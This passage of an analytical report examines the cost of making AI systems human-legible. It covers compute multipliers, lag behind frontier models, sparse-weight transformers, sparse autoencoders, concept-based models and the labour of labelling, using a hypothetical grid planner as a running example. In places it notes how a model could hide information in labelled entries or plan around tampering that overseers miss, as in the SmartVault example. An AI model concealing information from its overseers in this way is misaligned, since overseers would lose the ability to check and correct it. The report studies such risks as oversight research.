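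The value of g also changes over time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3, and outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of progress doubles ln g and halves every lag in the table. The safe design would still be as far behind its rivals in ability, because they would gain twice as much in each month of delay.

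### Measuring the delay directly

If the frontier advances steadily on some scale, an assessor can measure the lag without estimating k. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch's regularly updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built. The Epoch AI dashboard shows the best score rising 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis gave a rate of about 15. At 14 points a year, a constrained system that scores seven points below the baseline is six months behind.

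Ho and colleagues' work links this scale to the multiplier. Within the Llama families, capability rose by about 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so a tenfold difference in compute corresponded to 0.39 units. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year, so a k of 10 equals about eight months. This matches the table's row for sixfold algorithmic progress but does not independently support it, because both figures rely on the same Llama models.

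Epoch AI has used the index to measure how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap in scores was eight points. At 14 points a year, however, an eight-point gap should correspond to a lag of about seven months.

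Part of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch defined catching up. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the index. It counted an open model as level with an older leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. OpenAI took even longer to cover the same distance, since GPT-5.5, which scores about eight points higher than GPT-5, came eight and a half months after it. The same gap in ability can therefore appear as a lag of four months or of more than eight, so an assessor who compares a lag with a developer's lead has to measure both in the same way.

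Open models are not constrained designs, and their lag reflects differences in money and timing as well as method. Epoch AI also suspects that four months is too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

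A single index can hide such differences altogether. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A legible model could likewise come close to the baseline overall but be far behind in the one job it is meant for. The grid planner would have no score at all, because Ho and colleagues included only models with results on at least four benchmarks.

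METR's task horizon offers another route to the lag. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, on which the model should succeed half the time. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating the AI's success to the human time. If the frontier horizon doubles every d months, then

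$$\text{lag in months} = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H_{\text{baseline}}}{H_{\text{constrained}}}\right)$$

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration since 2024. More recent estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months. If a constrained system has a two-hour horizon and the baseline has an eight-hour one, the constrained system is two doublings behind, which is a lag of about eight months at the recent rate or fourteen at the older one.

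The method works poorly for the most capable systems. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. In an earlier version of the suite's results, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). At one doubling every four months, that interval spans 15 months of progress. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026), so there was little data to constrain the upper end. Errors in the human completion times add to the uncertainty. METR (2026) roughly estimated that correcting for them might cut the longest horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out a cut of 60% or none at all.

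METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker where the work calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI are shorter than benchmark horizons and grew far more slowly between June and October 2026. If he is right, a given ratio between two systems' horizons on such work represents a longer lag than METR's doubling time implies. This matters particularly for legible designs, because people have most reason to want a legible system for tasks where they cannot easily check its answers, and benchmarks measure the rate of progress least well on those tasks.

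### Inference overhead and money

A developer can see from the lag how late a design will be, but an operator also needs to know its inference overhead. This overhead is a percentage that doesn't reflect the number of uses, so the operator has to convert it into a yearly sum. If each answer normally takes a penny's worth of computing, a 100% overhead adds £3.65 a year at one answer a day and almost £88 million a year at a million answers an hour.

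A developer can also use more inference compute in place of training compute. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system, generates many candidate programs and selects a few to submit. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a small version generating a million candidates per problem beat a version that had about 100 times as much training compute but generated only a thousand. The developer of a constrained design could similarly accept a thousandfold inference overhead to avoid a hundredfold increase in training compute, if the task allows that many attempts and the system can identify the good ones. A full description of the design therefore needs both k and the overhead, and both should refer to the same level of performance.

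Money is the only unit that covers chips, electricity and salaries together, so it suits investors and regulators. METR also used money in its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It stressed that the figure was very uncertain, and contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. The cost of a legible world model should also include failed attempts, which an assessor will miss by counting only the final training run.

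A cost stated in money also depends on the date and the target. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. A k of 10 would have added $450 million. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the same multiplier would add almost $1.6 billion for a frontier model one year later. But for a developer who only wanted to match the original GPT-4, the extra cost would fall each year as chips and algorithms improved. A total in money does not show how much of the delay the developer could avoid by spending more.

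### When the conversions fail

Some jobs have a hard threshold. Suppose a regulator forbids the grid operator to use any planner whose plans overload a line more than once a year. If the readable planner causes three overloads a year, the operator can't use it, even if it is only two months behind the baseline on average. It may be acceptable at two years behind if it causes only one. The assessor then needs to know when the design will meet the threshold, and it never will if its loss curve flattens out first. Davidson and colleagues met the same difficulty with software that lets language models browse the web or run programs. No amount of training enables a language model to do these things without such software, so the software has no meaningful compute-equivalent gain.

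The conversions also fail when the main cost is human labour. In the step-checking example, people labelled 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning. Even at five seconds a label, that is about 1,100 hours of work, but the extra training took only around 0.001% of the compute used to train the original model, so a compute multiplier would miss nearly all of the labour. A legible world model may need people to name thousands of concepts and check that the system uses them properly, and their productivity will not grow fifteenfold each year just because effective compute does. Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, causes a similar problem. If the readable planner has to work through its forecast one step at a time, extra chips may not make it any faster, and an operator with a minute to respond to a failed line cannot wait for it.

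Finally, the lag formula assumes that the constrained design benefits from every general improvement in algorithms. This is doubtful for a legible world model, because researchers develop most new methods for ordinary neural networks and the methods may not suit a system built from human concepts. In the extreme case it gains from more compute but not from better algorithms. With compute growing fivefold and algorithms threefold, its multiplier then triples every year, and after T years its lag behind the frontier is

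$$\text{lag}(T) = \frac{\ln k + T \ln 3}{\ln 15}$$

A design with a k of 10 would be 10 months behind today, 15 next year and 20 the year after. A developer whose lead is longer than the initial delay might have no lead left two years later. The multiplier could also shrink, since legible methods have had far less research than ordinary ones and may have easier improvements left to find. A single measurement of k cannot show whether it is growing or shrinking, so an assessor needs at least two, taken some time apart and against the best baseline at each date.

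## Estimating the training cost of a human-legible world model

To estimate the compute multiplier of a legible world model that hasn't been built, an assessor has to train small versions, compare them with ordinary models, and extrapolate to the size the developer has in mind. Researchers already forecast the loss of ordinary language models this way, but a legible design needs an extra check because a small version may be readable when a large one is not.

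### Measuring the multiplier on small models

The procedure has six steps.

1. Set a standard of legibility before training anything. For the grid planner, engineers might have to say correctly what an internal entry records, and how changing it would change the plan, for at least 90% of a random sample of entries.
2. Train ordinary models at several sizes and record the compute and loss of each.
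3. Train legible models at several sizes on the same data, with the same amount of tuning.
4. For each legible model, find the compute at which an ordinary model would reach the same loss. Divide the legible model's compute by this figure to get k.
5. Test every legible model against the standard, and set aside the k of any that fails.
6. Fit a curve to each set of losses and use the two curves to estimate k at full size.

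Suppose the planner's developer trains four legible versions, each with ten times the compute of the one before.

| Compute of the legible planner (smallest = 1) | Compute at which an ordinary planner matches its loss | k | Entries that engineers read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 96% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 8.5 | 94% |
| 100 | 9.4 | 11 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 74 | 13 | 78% |

The largest planner fails the 90% standard, so the k of 13 is for a system that engineers cannot reliably read. The developer would have to tighten the constraint at that size, which would probably raise the loss and therefore k. The comparison also requires ordinary models that are much smaller than the legible ones. In this example, the smallest legible planner matches an ordinary model trained with about a seventh of the compute. If k were 1,000, the developer would need ordinary models trained with a thousandth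 of the compute.

To extrapolate, suppose that the part of the loss that falls with compute is A·C⁻ᵃ for the ordinary model and B·C⁻ᵇ for the legible one. A legible model trained with compute C matches an ordinary model trained with C/k, so B·C⁻ᵇ = A·(C/k)⁻ᵃ. Solving for k gives

$$k = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/a} C^{\,1-b/a}$$

If b/a is 0.9, k grows as C^0.1, so a million-fold increase in compute multiplies k by 10^0.6, or about 4. The planner's figures follow this pattern, so its k would reach 27 at a million times the smallest model's compute. If b/a were 0.8, the same increase would multiply k by 16, and if b were larger than a, k would fall as the models grew.

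Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such a distance. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) fitted a similar formula to 35 small language models, with width in place of compute. The exponent for width was 0.038, with a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.041, or about 9% either way. If an assessor had estimated b/a at 0.9 with the same 9% error, the factor of 4 could be anything from 1.3 to 12.

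If larger models hold more knowledge that fits no human concept, k would rise with model size. But a larger model also has more room to represent each concept separately, so the constraint may limit it less than it limits a small one, and k could fall.

### Training with mostly zero weights

A neuron in an ordinary language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity reveals little about what the model is computing. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make this spreading difficult in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code and forced nearly all the weights (the strengths of the connections inside the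 network) to be zero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many concepts.

After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell steadily over roughly the first half of training, from all the weights to only about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also limited how many of the model's internal channels could be active at once, usually to a quarter.

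They then searched for circuits, which are small sets of parts and connections that can do one job without the rest of the model. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a search procedure switched off as many parts as it could while holding the loss on that task at 0.15. Switching a part off meant freezing it at its average activity, so that it no longer carried information about the input. They measured legibility by the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

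Circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model with a similar loss on its main training data. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, the model performed far worse on the task, so it depended on those parts.

Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand. In the one that closes strings, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, then carries this information to the end of the string. Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to make a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar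 ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the size of a circuit, because the researchers predicted a mistake they had not yet seen.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a human-legible model needs 100 to 1,000 times more compute, for both training and inference, than an ordinary model of comparable capability. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, that means a delay of 20 to 31 months. They give a single range rather than a separate k for each model size, so an assessor can't use it to estimate how k changes with scale.

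Part of the extra training time comes from hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but part of each training step still multiplies two dense matrices, however few weights the model keeps. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not make sparse multiplication as fast as dense, since they would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. An assessor should therefore report the chip time a design takes as well as the arithmetic it needs.

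The method has also worked only on small models. Going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the model interpretable "remains a challenge". Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They hope instead to build a series of them, up to the level of GPT-3, and look in them for patterns that ordinary models also have.

The results on scale are mixed. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, widening the model improved both its loss and its legibility. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* takes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. But training on more text lowered the loss while generally making the circuits larger. A developer who trains for longer to make up for the sparsity constraint may therefore lose some of the legibility it was meant to provide, and only the test in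 step 5 would show whether this had happened.

### How much of a sparse model people can read

Later work has supported the claim that sparse models are easier to read but weakened the case for treating small circuits as explanations. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, recognising questions, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

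The search for circuits was less reliable. Drori used it to look for a circuit that follows a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when", which the model had no reason to contain. The search found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. In another test, Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences about two people of opposite genders. Many of the circuits it found failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the whole model got 81% of those cases right. These circuits were therefore doing the task differently from the model.

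Drori blames the search, not sparse training. Drori switched parts off by setting them to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than freezing them at their averages, but suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits. Even so, the 16-fold figure compares the smallest circuits a search could find, and those circuits may leave out things the model normally uses. An assessor who uses circuit size as the standard of legibility should also check that the circuits predict the whole model's behaviour on new inputs, as the bracket circuit did.

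Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights rather than circuits. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A weight passed only if its rule held up on new text. In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights in two ordinary models. Among weights with a large effect on the sparse model's predictions, roughly a quarter passed. Sparse training therefore makes a large difference, but 85% of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what it contributes.

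### A cheaper constraint

Korznikov and colleagues limited how many neurons could be active at once, without restricting the weights. In each layer of their main model, the block that holds most of the neurons could use only eight of its 8,192 neurons at a time. They trained all 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, varying the number of neurons and how many could be active.

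Following the matching step of the procedure, the comparison used an ordinary model with the same loss as the sparse model. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many neurons. The legibility test had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The language model guessed correctly 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the ordinary one, where chance is 50%.

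A layer with eight times as many neurons needs only about 5.7 times the arithmetic, counting all its weights, because its attention is the same size. If the software skips the output weights of inactive neurons, it needs about three times the arithmetic. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so k is somewhere around three to six. That is far less than 100, but the constraint was weaker, because attention stayed as dense as before, and the subject was easier, because children's stories require much less knowledge than Python code.

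The penalty may also grow with model size. In the widest models, with eight neurons active at a time, 23% of the neurons almost never fired, and much of the extra width was therefore wasted. Korznikov and colleagues are more hopeful, noting that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, already expand this kind of width by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in compute.

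### Adding legibility after training

A developer could also train an ordinary model and make it readable afterwards. Gao and colleagues tried this with "bridges", which translate between the activity of an existing ordinary model and a sparse model trained alongside it. Training rewards the pair for giving the same predictions when the computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's record of whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark and passed the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on the punctuation after a line of code, worked less well. The researchers call these results preliminary, and the developer still has to pay to train a sparse model.

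The best-known attempt to estimate the compute this approach needs is OpenAI's work on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes a model's activity at one point as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, then tries to rebuild the activity from that description. The OpenAI team trained one with 16 million features. When they replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the rebuilt version, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. So k was about 10, not counting the compute used to train the autoencoder.

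By an older measure, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. That measure compares the performance lost by using the autoencoder with the performance lost by setting the layer's activity to zero. Zeroing the layer does so much damage that almost any autoencoder looks good by comparison. A developer who saw only the 98.2% would think that making the layer legible had barely reduced the model's performance.

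The features also fell far short of fully explaining GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many of them had no clear meaning, that there was no good way to check the interpretations, and that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. The text needed to finish training grew as the 0.65 power of the number of features, and the computation for each word grows roughly in proportion to that number. On this trend, an autoencoder with a billion features would take about 900 times as much compute to train as one with 16 million. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues expect the trend to break eventually because there would be too little text to train each feature, so the true figure could be higher.

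They also found that larger models needed larger autoencoders for the same accuracy, and that the accuracy improved more slowly as the autoencoder grew. Their fitted formula predicts that, with 32 features active at a time, about a fifth of the variation in GPT-4's activity would remain unexplained however long the list of features became. Both results concern the accuracy of the rebuilt activity, not k, but a similar lower limit on the model's loss would leave k undefined for any loss below it.

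Since then, researchers have found more reasons to doubt that such tools recover what a model is doing. Korznikov and colleagues could test this directly because they already knew the working parts of their sparse model. The features that an autoencoder found had an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to imitate a whole block of the network instead of rebuilding its output, scored 0.71. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a toy example in which a transcoder that spans several layers turns a calculation with many steps into a sum of single steps, which behaves the same but hides how the original worked. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons in these blocks are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's.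 If so, some kinds of analysis may not need the extra network.

The recent method that needs the least training compute modifies the weights of a trained model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each attention and feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with the product of two sparse matrices, then adjusted the remaining values. The process used 20.6 million tokens of text. A sparse model trained from scratch needed 2.88 billion tokens to reach almost the same loss, 3.45 compared with 3.44.

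That comparison leaves out the cost of training GPT-2 Small, which makes sense for someone who already has the model but not for a developer starting from nothing. The developer would pay to train the ordinary model, pay less than 1% more to convert it, and accept whatever loss the conversion adds. The constraint was also mild, since about 32% of the weights remained, compared with 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each of the resulting units represents a single concept.

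### Models built around named concepts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention among the ways to build interpretable models. In all three, the concepts emerge during training, and people have to work out afterwards what the parts mean. Developers of a concept-based language model instead start by writing a list of named concepts. They label examples of each and make the model's predictions pass through a layer with one entry per concept. For the grid planner, the entries might be the temperature and load of every line, the state of every transformer, and the weather at each substation.

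Of these designs, this one is the closest to a human-legible world model, but its labels can still mislead. Training rewards better predictions, so an entry labelled "line temperature" can also hold other information. If wind direction helps the forecast and has no entry of its own, the model might encode it in the third decimal place of the temperature. The engineers would see a sensible temperature and not notice the information about wind.

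The list will also leave out things the model needs. A developer can give the model an unnamed channel for these, which improves performance but is as opaque as an ordinary network. Suppose the planner has a k of 1.5 with such a channel and 9 without it. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.5, even though much of the planning might happen in the channel, where no engineer can read it. An independent assessor should measure k with and without the channel, against an ordinary model trained on the same data. The assessor should also change individual entries and check whether the plans change as the entries' names imply. If raising a line's recorded temperature to a dangerous level has no effect on the plan, the planner is getting its information from somewhere else.

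### The labour of naming and checking

None of these multipliers includes human labour. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had picked for their apparent simplicity. At that rate, all 20 tasks would take a month of working days, even though each is a choice between two short pieces of code.

Naming every part of a large model would cost far more. If a person needed five minutes for each of the 16 million features in OpenAI's autoencoder, the work would take 1.3 million hours. At $150 an hour, the rate METR used in its trial, that would cost $200 million, four times the estimate Davidson and colleagues cite for GPT-4's training compute. With a billion features, it would cost $12.5 billion.

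Language models can do much of the naming. For each weight, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's system generated 100 candidate rules and kept the best. But automatic labels can be wrong. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored well on an earlier automatic test because the test penalized false alarms too lightly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim guard against this by also checking that the weight has little effect where the rule implies it should not matter.

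Checking labels takes much less work than naming entries if a sample is enough. To estimate the share of correct labels to within two percentage points, when the true share is about 90%, an assessor needs to check around 860 entries. At five minutes each, that is 72 hours of work, almost regardless of the model's size. But a sample only measures how reliable the labels are on average. If one entry out of a million records that someone has tampered with the camera, and its label is wrong, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

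Developers may also have to repeat the work for each new model. Barez and colleagues list instability as a known failure of autoencoders, meaning that two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce different features. Names written for one version may therefore not fit the next. Developers of a concept-based model can reuse the list of concepts and the labelled examples, but they still have to check that the new model uses each concept as named.

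### From readable circuits to a readable world model

A circuit shows how a model gets from an input to one particular output. A readable world model would have to show what the system takes to be true, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, including on matters nobody thought to turn into a task. The circuits people have understood so far close strings, count brackets and track whether a variable holds text. In a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the Alignment Forum post announcing the work, Kokotajlo pointed out that the circuitry for a system's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

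Size is not the only difficulty, because a circuit's components also have connections that the circuit doesn't use. The components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The bracket circuit's components have 1,500 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing in advance which task to look for. Someone inspecting a world model for signs of tampering would not know that.

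Readable parts may also have misleading connections. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability research, explains that a model's features share a limited number of internal channels, so two features that never interact in practice can appear strongly linked. Sparse weights reduce this problem, but they don't ensure that the concepts are human ones. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. Making the weights sparser would not remove that kind of ontology mismatch.

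For these reasons, a legible world model could require more than the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in training compute that Gao and colleagues report. It could also require less, because people may not need to read every step of the computation. An engineer who doubts a plan wants to know what temperature the planner predicts for a certain line, and an accurate entry provides that even if nobody can follow the arithmetic behind it. Developers could then leave most of the weights dense and focus on making the entries accurate and ensuring that the planner relies on them.

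## Estimating the performance lost to legibility

Extra training can make up for a legibility constraint only if the legible model can represent what the ordinary one has learned. Suppose wind direction affects how fast power lines cool, but the readable grid planner has no entry for it. More training will bring the planner's forecasts closer to the best possible without knowing wind direction, but never beyond that. The constraint has raised E, the part of the loss-curve formula that extra compute cannot remove. The performance lost to legibility is the gap between the two systems' values of E, converted into something the buyer cares about, such as wasted electricity.

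An assessor cannot yet measure how much performance a world model of useful size loses by being legible. The evidence comes from theoretical arguments and from other kinds of system: models that predict from tables of data, a chess program, and language models that write out their reasoning.

### The argument that legible models fall behind

Let F be the set of all models that a developer could train for a job, and H the part of F that people can read. The best model in H cannot beat the best model in F, because F contains everything in H:

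$$\min_{f \in H} L(f) \;\ge\; \min_{f \in F} L(f)$$

The two sides may be equal, though. They differ only if some knowledge that helps with the job has no readable form.

One reason to expect such knowledge, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that gradient descent may learn things that human science could reach only with far more computation. In one of their examples, the SmartVault's AI has learned that transistors behave in a way that causes memory errors under conditions that look harmless to a person. People do not know the physical principles behind this behavior, so a model limited to human concepts would wrongly predict that the computer will work normally.

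The argument needs four premises:

1. The job rewards knowledge that people do not have.
2. An unconstrained learner acquires that knowledge.
3. People cannot learn the concepts involved, at least within the developer's time and budget.
4. No model made of concepts that people do have predicts the same things equally well.

If all four hold, a system restricted to human concepts does the job worse. Christiano and his co-authors say a developer could avoid the dangers of the SmartVault by never building systems that choose plans people can't follow. But they worry that such systems will be very effective, so someone will have a strong incentive to build them and may deploy them despite the risk. The performance gap therefore matters to safety even if one careful developer accepts it.

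None of the premises is certain. Engineers already understand the physics of a power line well, so an opaque planner may have little to discover there, though it might find patterns in demand that nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues also leave open whether unconstrained learners think in unfamiliar terms. They think language models may mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to identify, and that the models may become harder to understand as they pass human ability.

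Christiano and colleagues also doubt that people could never learn the new concepts. Once a predictor exists, people can study it directly instead of working out the same concepts from scratch. They imagine aliens who simulate our universe and give us the code. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of the code to familiar objects might take only a few. A developer facing competition would not have even those few years. But this makes the third premise a claim about time and money, and a developer with enough of both would recover the performance. The loss would be permanent only for concepts that people could not learn however much time and money they had.

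### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Researchers who work with tables of data have been the most resistant to the claim that no readable model predicts equally well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes this argument mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for a person's age or number of past arrests. On such data, she writes, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than much simpler models once the data is properly prepared.

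One of her examples is a project she worked on to predict electricity grid failures across New York City from repair tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms the researchers tried differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped them find faults in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models they found were sparse ones with meaningful features.

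This is good evidence that legibility helps people build a better system, but weaker evidence that the finished system has to be legible. A developer could use a legible model to clean the data and then train an opaque model on the result. An assessor would have to compare the two models on the cleaned data to find the performance lost to legibility.

Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in decisions about bail and parole. It draws on more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, which uses only age, sex and the number of past offences, had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on data from Broward County, Florida. However, COMPAS is a poor stand-in for an unconstrained baseline because, as Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Better evidence comes from other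 studies of reoffending, which found standard and interpretable machine learning about equally accurate, and from a 2018 contest on predicting credit defaults. The organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but one team submitted a model that people could read throughout. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds.

A simpler model may also lose less accuracy between the test and the real world. If clerks get 1% of items wrong, 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of three-item forms. Readers of a simple model can also correct for what it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, an engineer who can see that the grid planner doesn't account for a road closure can allow for it, but a user of the opaque planner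 may not realise that anything is missing.

For models made of rules, the developer can set the price of legibility in advance. The training procedure behind the three-rule model looks for the model f that minimises

$$\frac{\text{cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

Here λ is the accuracy that the developer will give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the procedure adds a rule only when the rule corrects at least 1% of the training cases. An assessor can run the procedure with several values of λ and plot accuracy on new cases against the number of rules. If accuracy stops rising after five rules, a five-rule limit does not reduce performance. Without such a search, an assessor can't easily tell whether a readable model scores poorly because of the constraint or because of a poor training method. Rudin notes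 that older methods could use 200 conditions where five would have done as well.

### Many good models for the same data

Rudin offers a general reason to expect accurate readable models. Data are finite, so many different models may fit a given dataset almost equally well. She calls them the Rashomon set. If f* is the most accurate model known, the set for a tolerance ε is

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^{*}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

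She argues that if the set is large and its members make varied predictions, simple functions can probably approximate some of them, and the set probably contains a readable model. She presents this as a theory and supports it by observing that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

Under this definition, the performance lost to legibility is the smallest ε at which R(ε) contains a readable model. Rudin expects this to be close to zero for many datasets, while Christiano and colleagues fear it may be large for predictors that have learned more than people know. Both could be right, since they are considering very different predictors.

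The Rashomon argument weakens as the amount of data grows. If a model that is right 80% of the time is tested on 1,000 cases, its measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so many rival models are indistinguishable from it. With a million cases the margin is 0.08 points, and a readable model that is one point less accurate is clearly worse. A hospital may have only a few thousand patients with a given disease, but a language model trains on trillions of words, and a planner with a good simulator can generate as much experience as its developer will pay for.

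A large set doesn't guarantee variety, either. A developer could train a thousand neural networks from different random starting points and find them all about equally accurate, yet people might not be able to understand any of them.

### Language, vision and planning

The people who compile a table have already chosen many of the concepts a model needs, such as age and past arrests, so the model only has to combine them. A language model starts with fragments of words, and a vision model with the brightness of individual pixels. These models have to form their own concepts before they can combine them, and a legibility constraint would restrict which concepts they can form.

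Rudin thinks readable models can succeed in vision too. Her example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it might match the bird's head, throat and feathers with examples of each, then add up the similarities. So far, she reports, such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks their developers built them from. But the readable layer sits on top of an ordinary network, which also learns how to measure similarity, so an observer can see which two heads the network treats as alike but not in what respect. The experiments show that the last step can be made readable with little loss of accuracy, but not what it would take to make the earlier steps readable.

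In planning, small errors can build up. If each forecast is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 50 forecasts is right throughout 61% of the time, compared with 36% if each is right 98% of the time. A one-point loss in accuracy per step, which Rudin could reasonably treat as negligible on tabular data, becomes a loss of about 25 points over the whole chain. A planner that checks its forecasts against new measurements and corrects itself will lose less, so the assessor should score whole plans rather than single predictions.

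Standards of legibility also differ. Rudin prefers models small enough for a person to see how all the variables work together, and cites the old finding that people can hold only about seven items in mind. A world model with entries for every line, transformer and substation in a country can't meet that standard, though engineers could still look up any single entry and understand it. This looser kind of legibility permits far more complex models but also has to work on far harder problems, so the results on three-rule models are weak evidence of how much performance is lost by requiring it.

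### Concepts that people can learn

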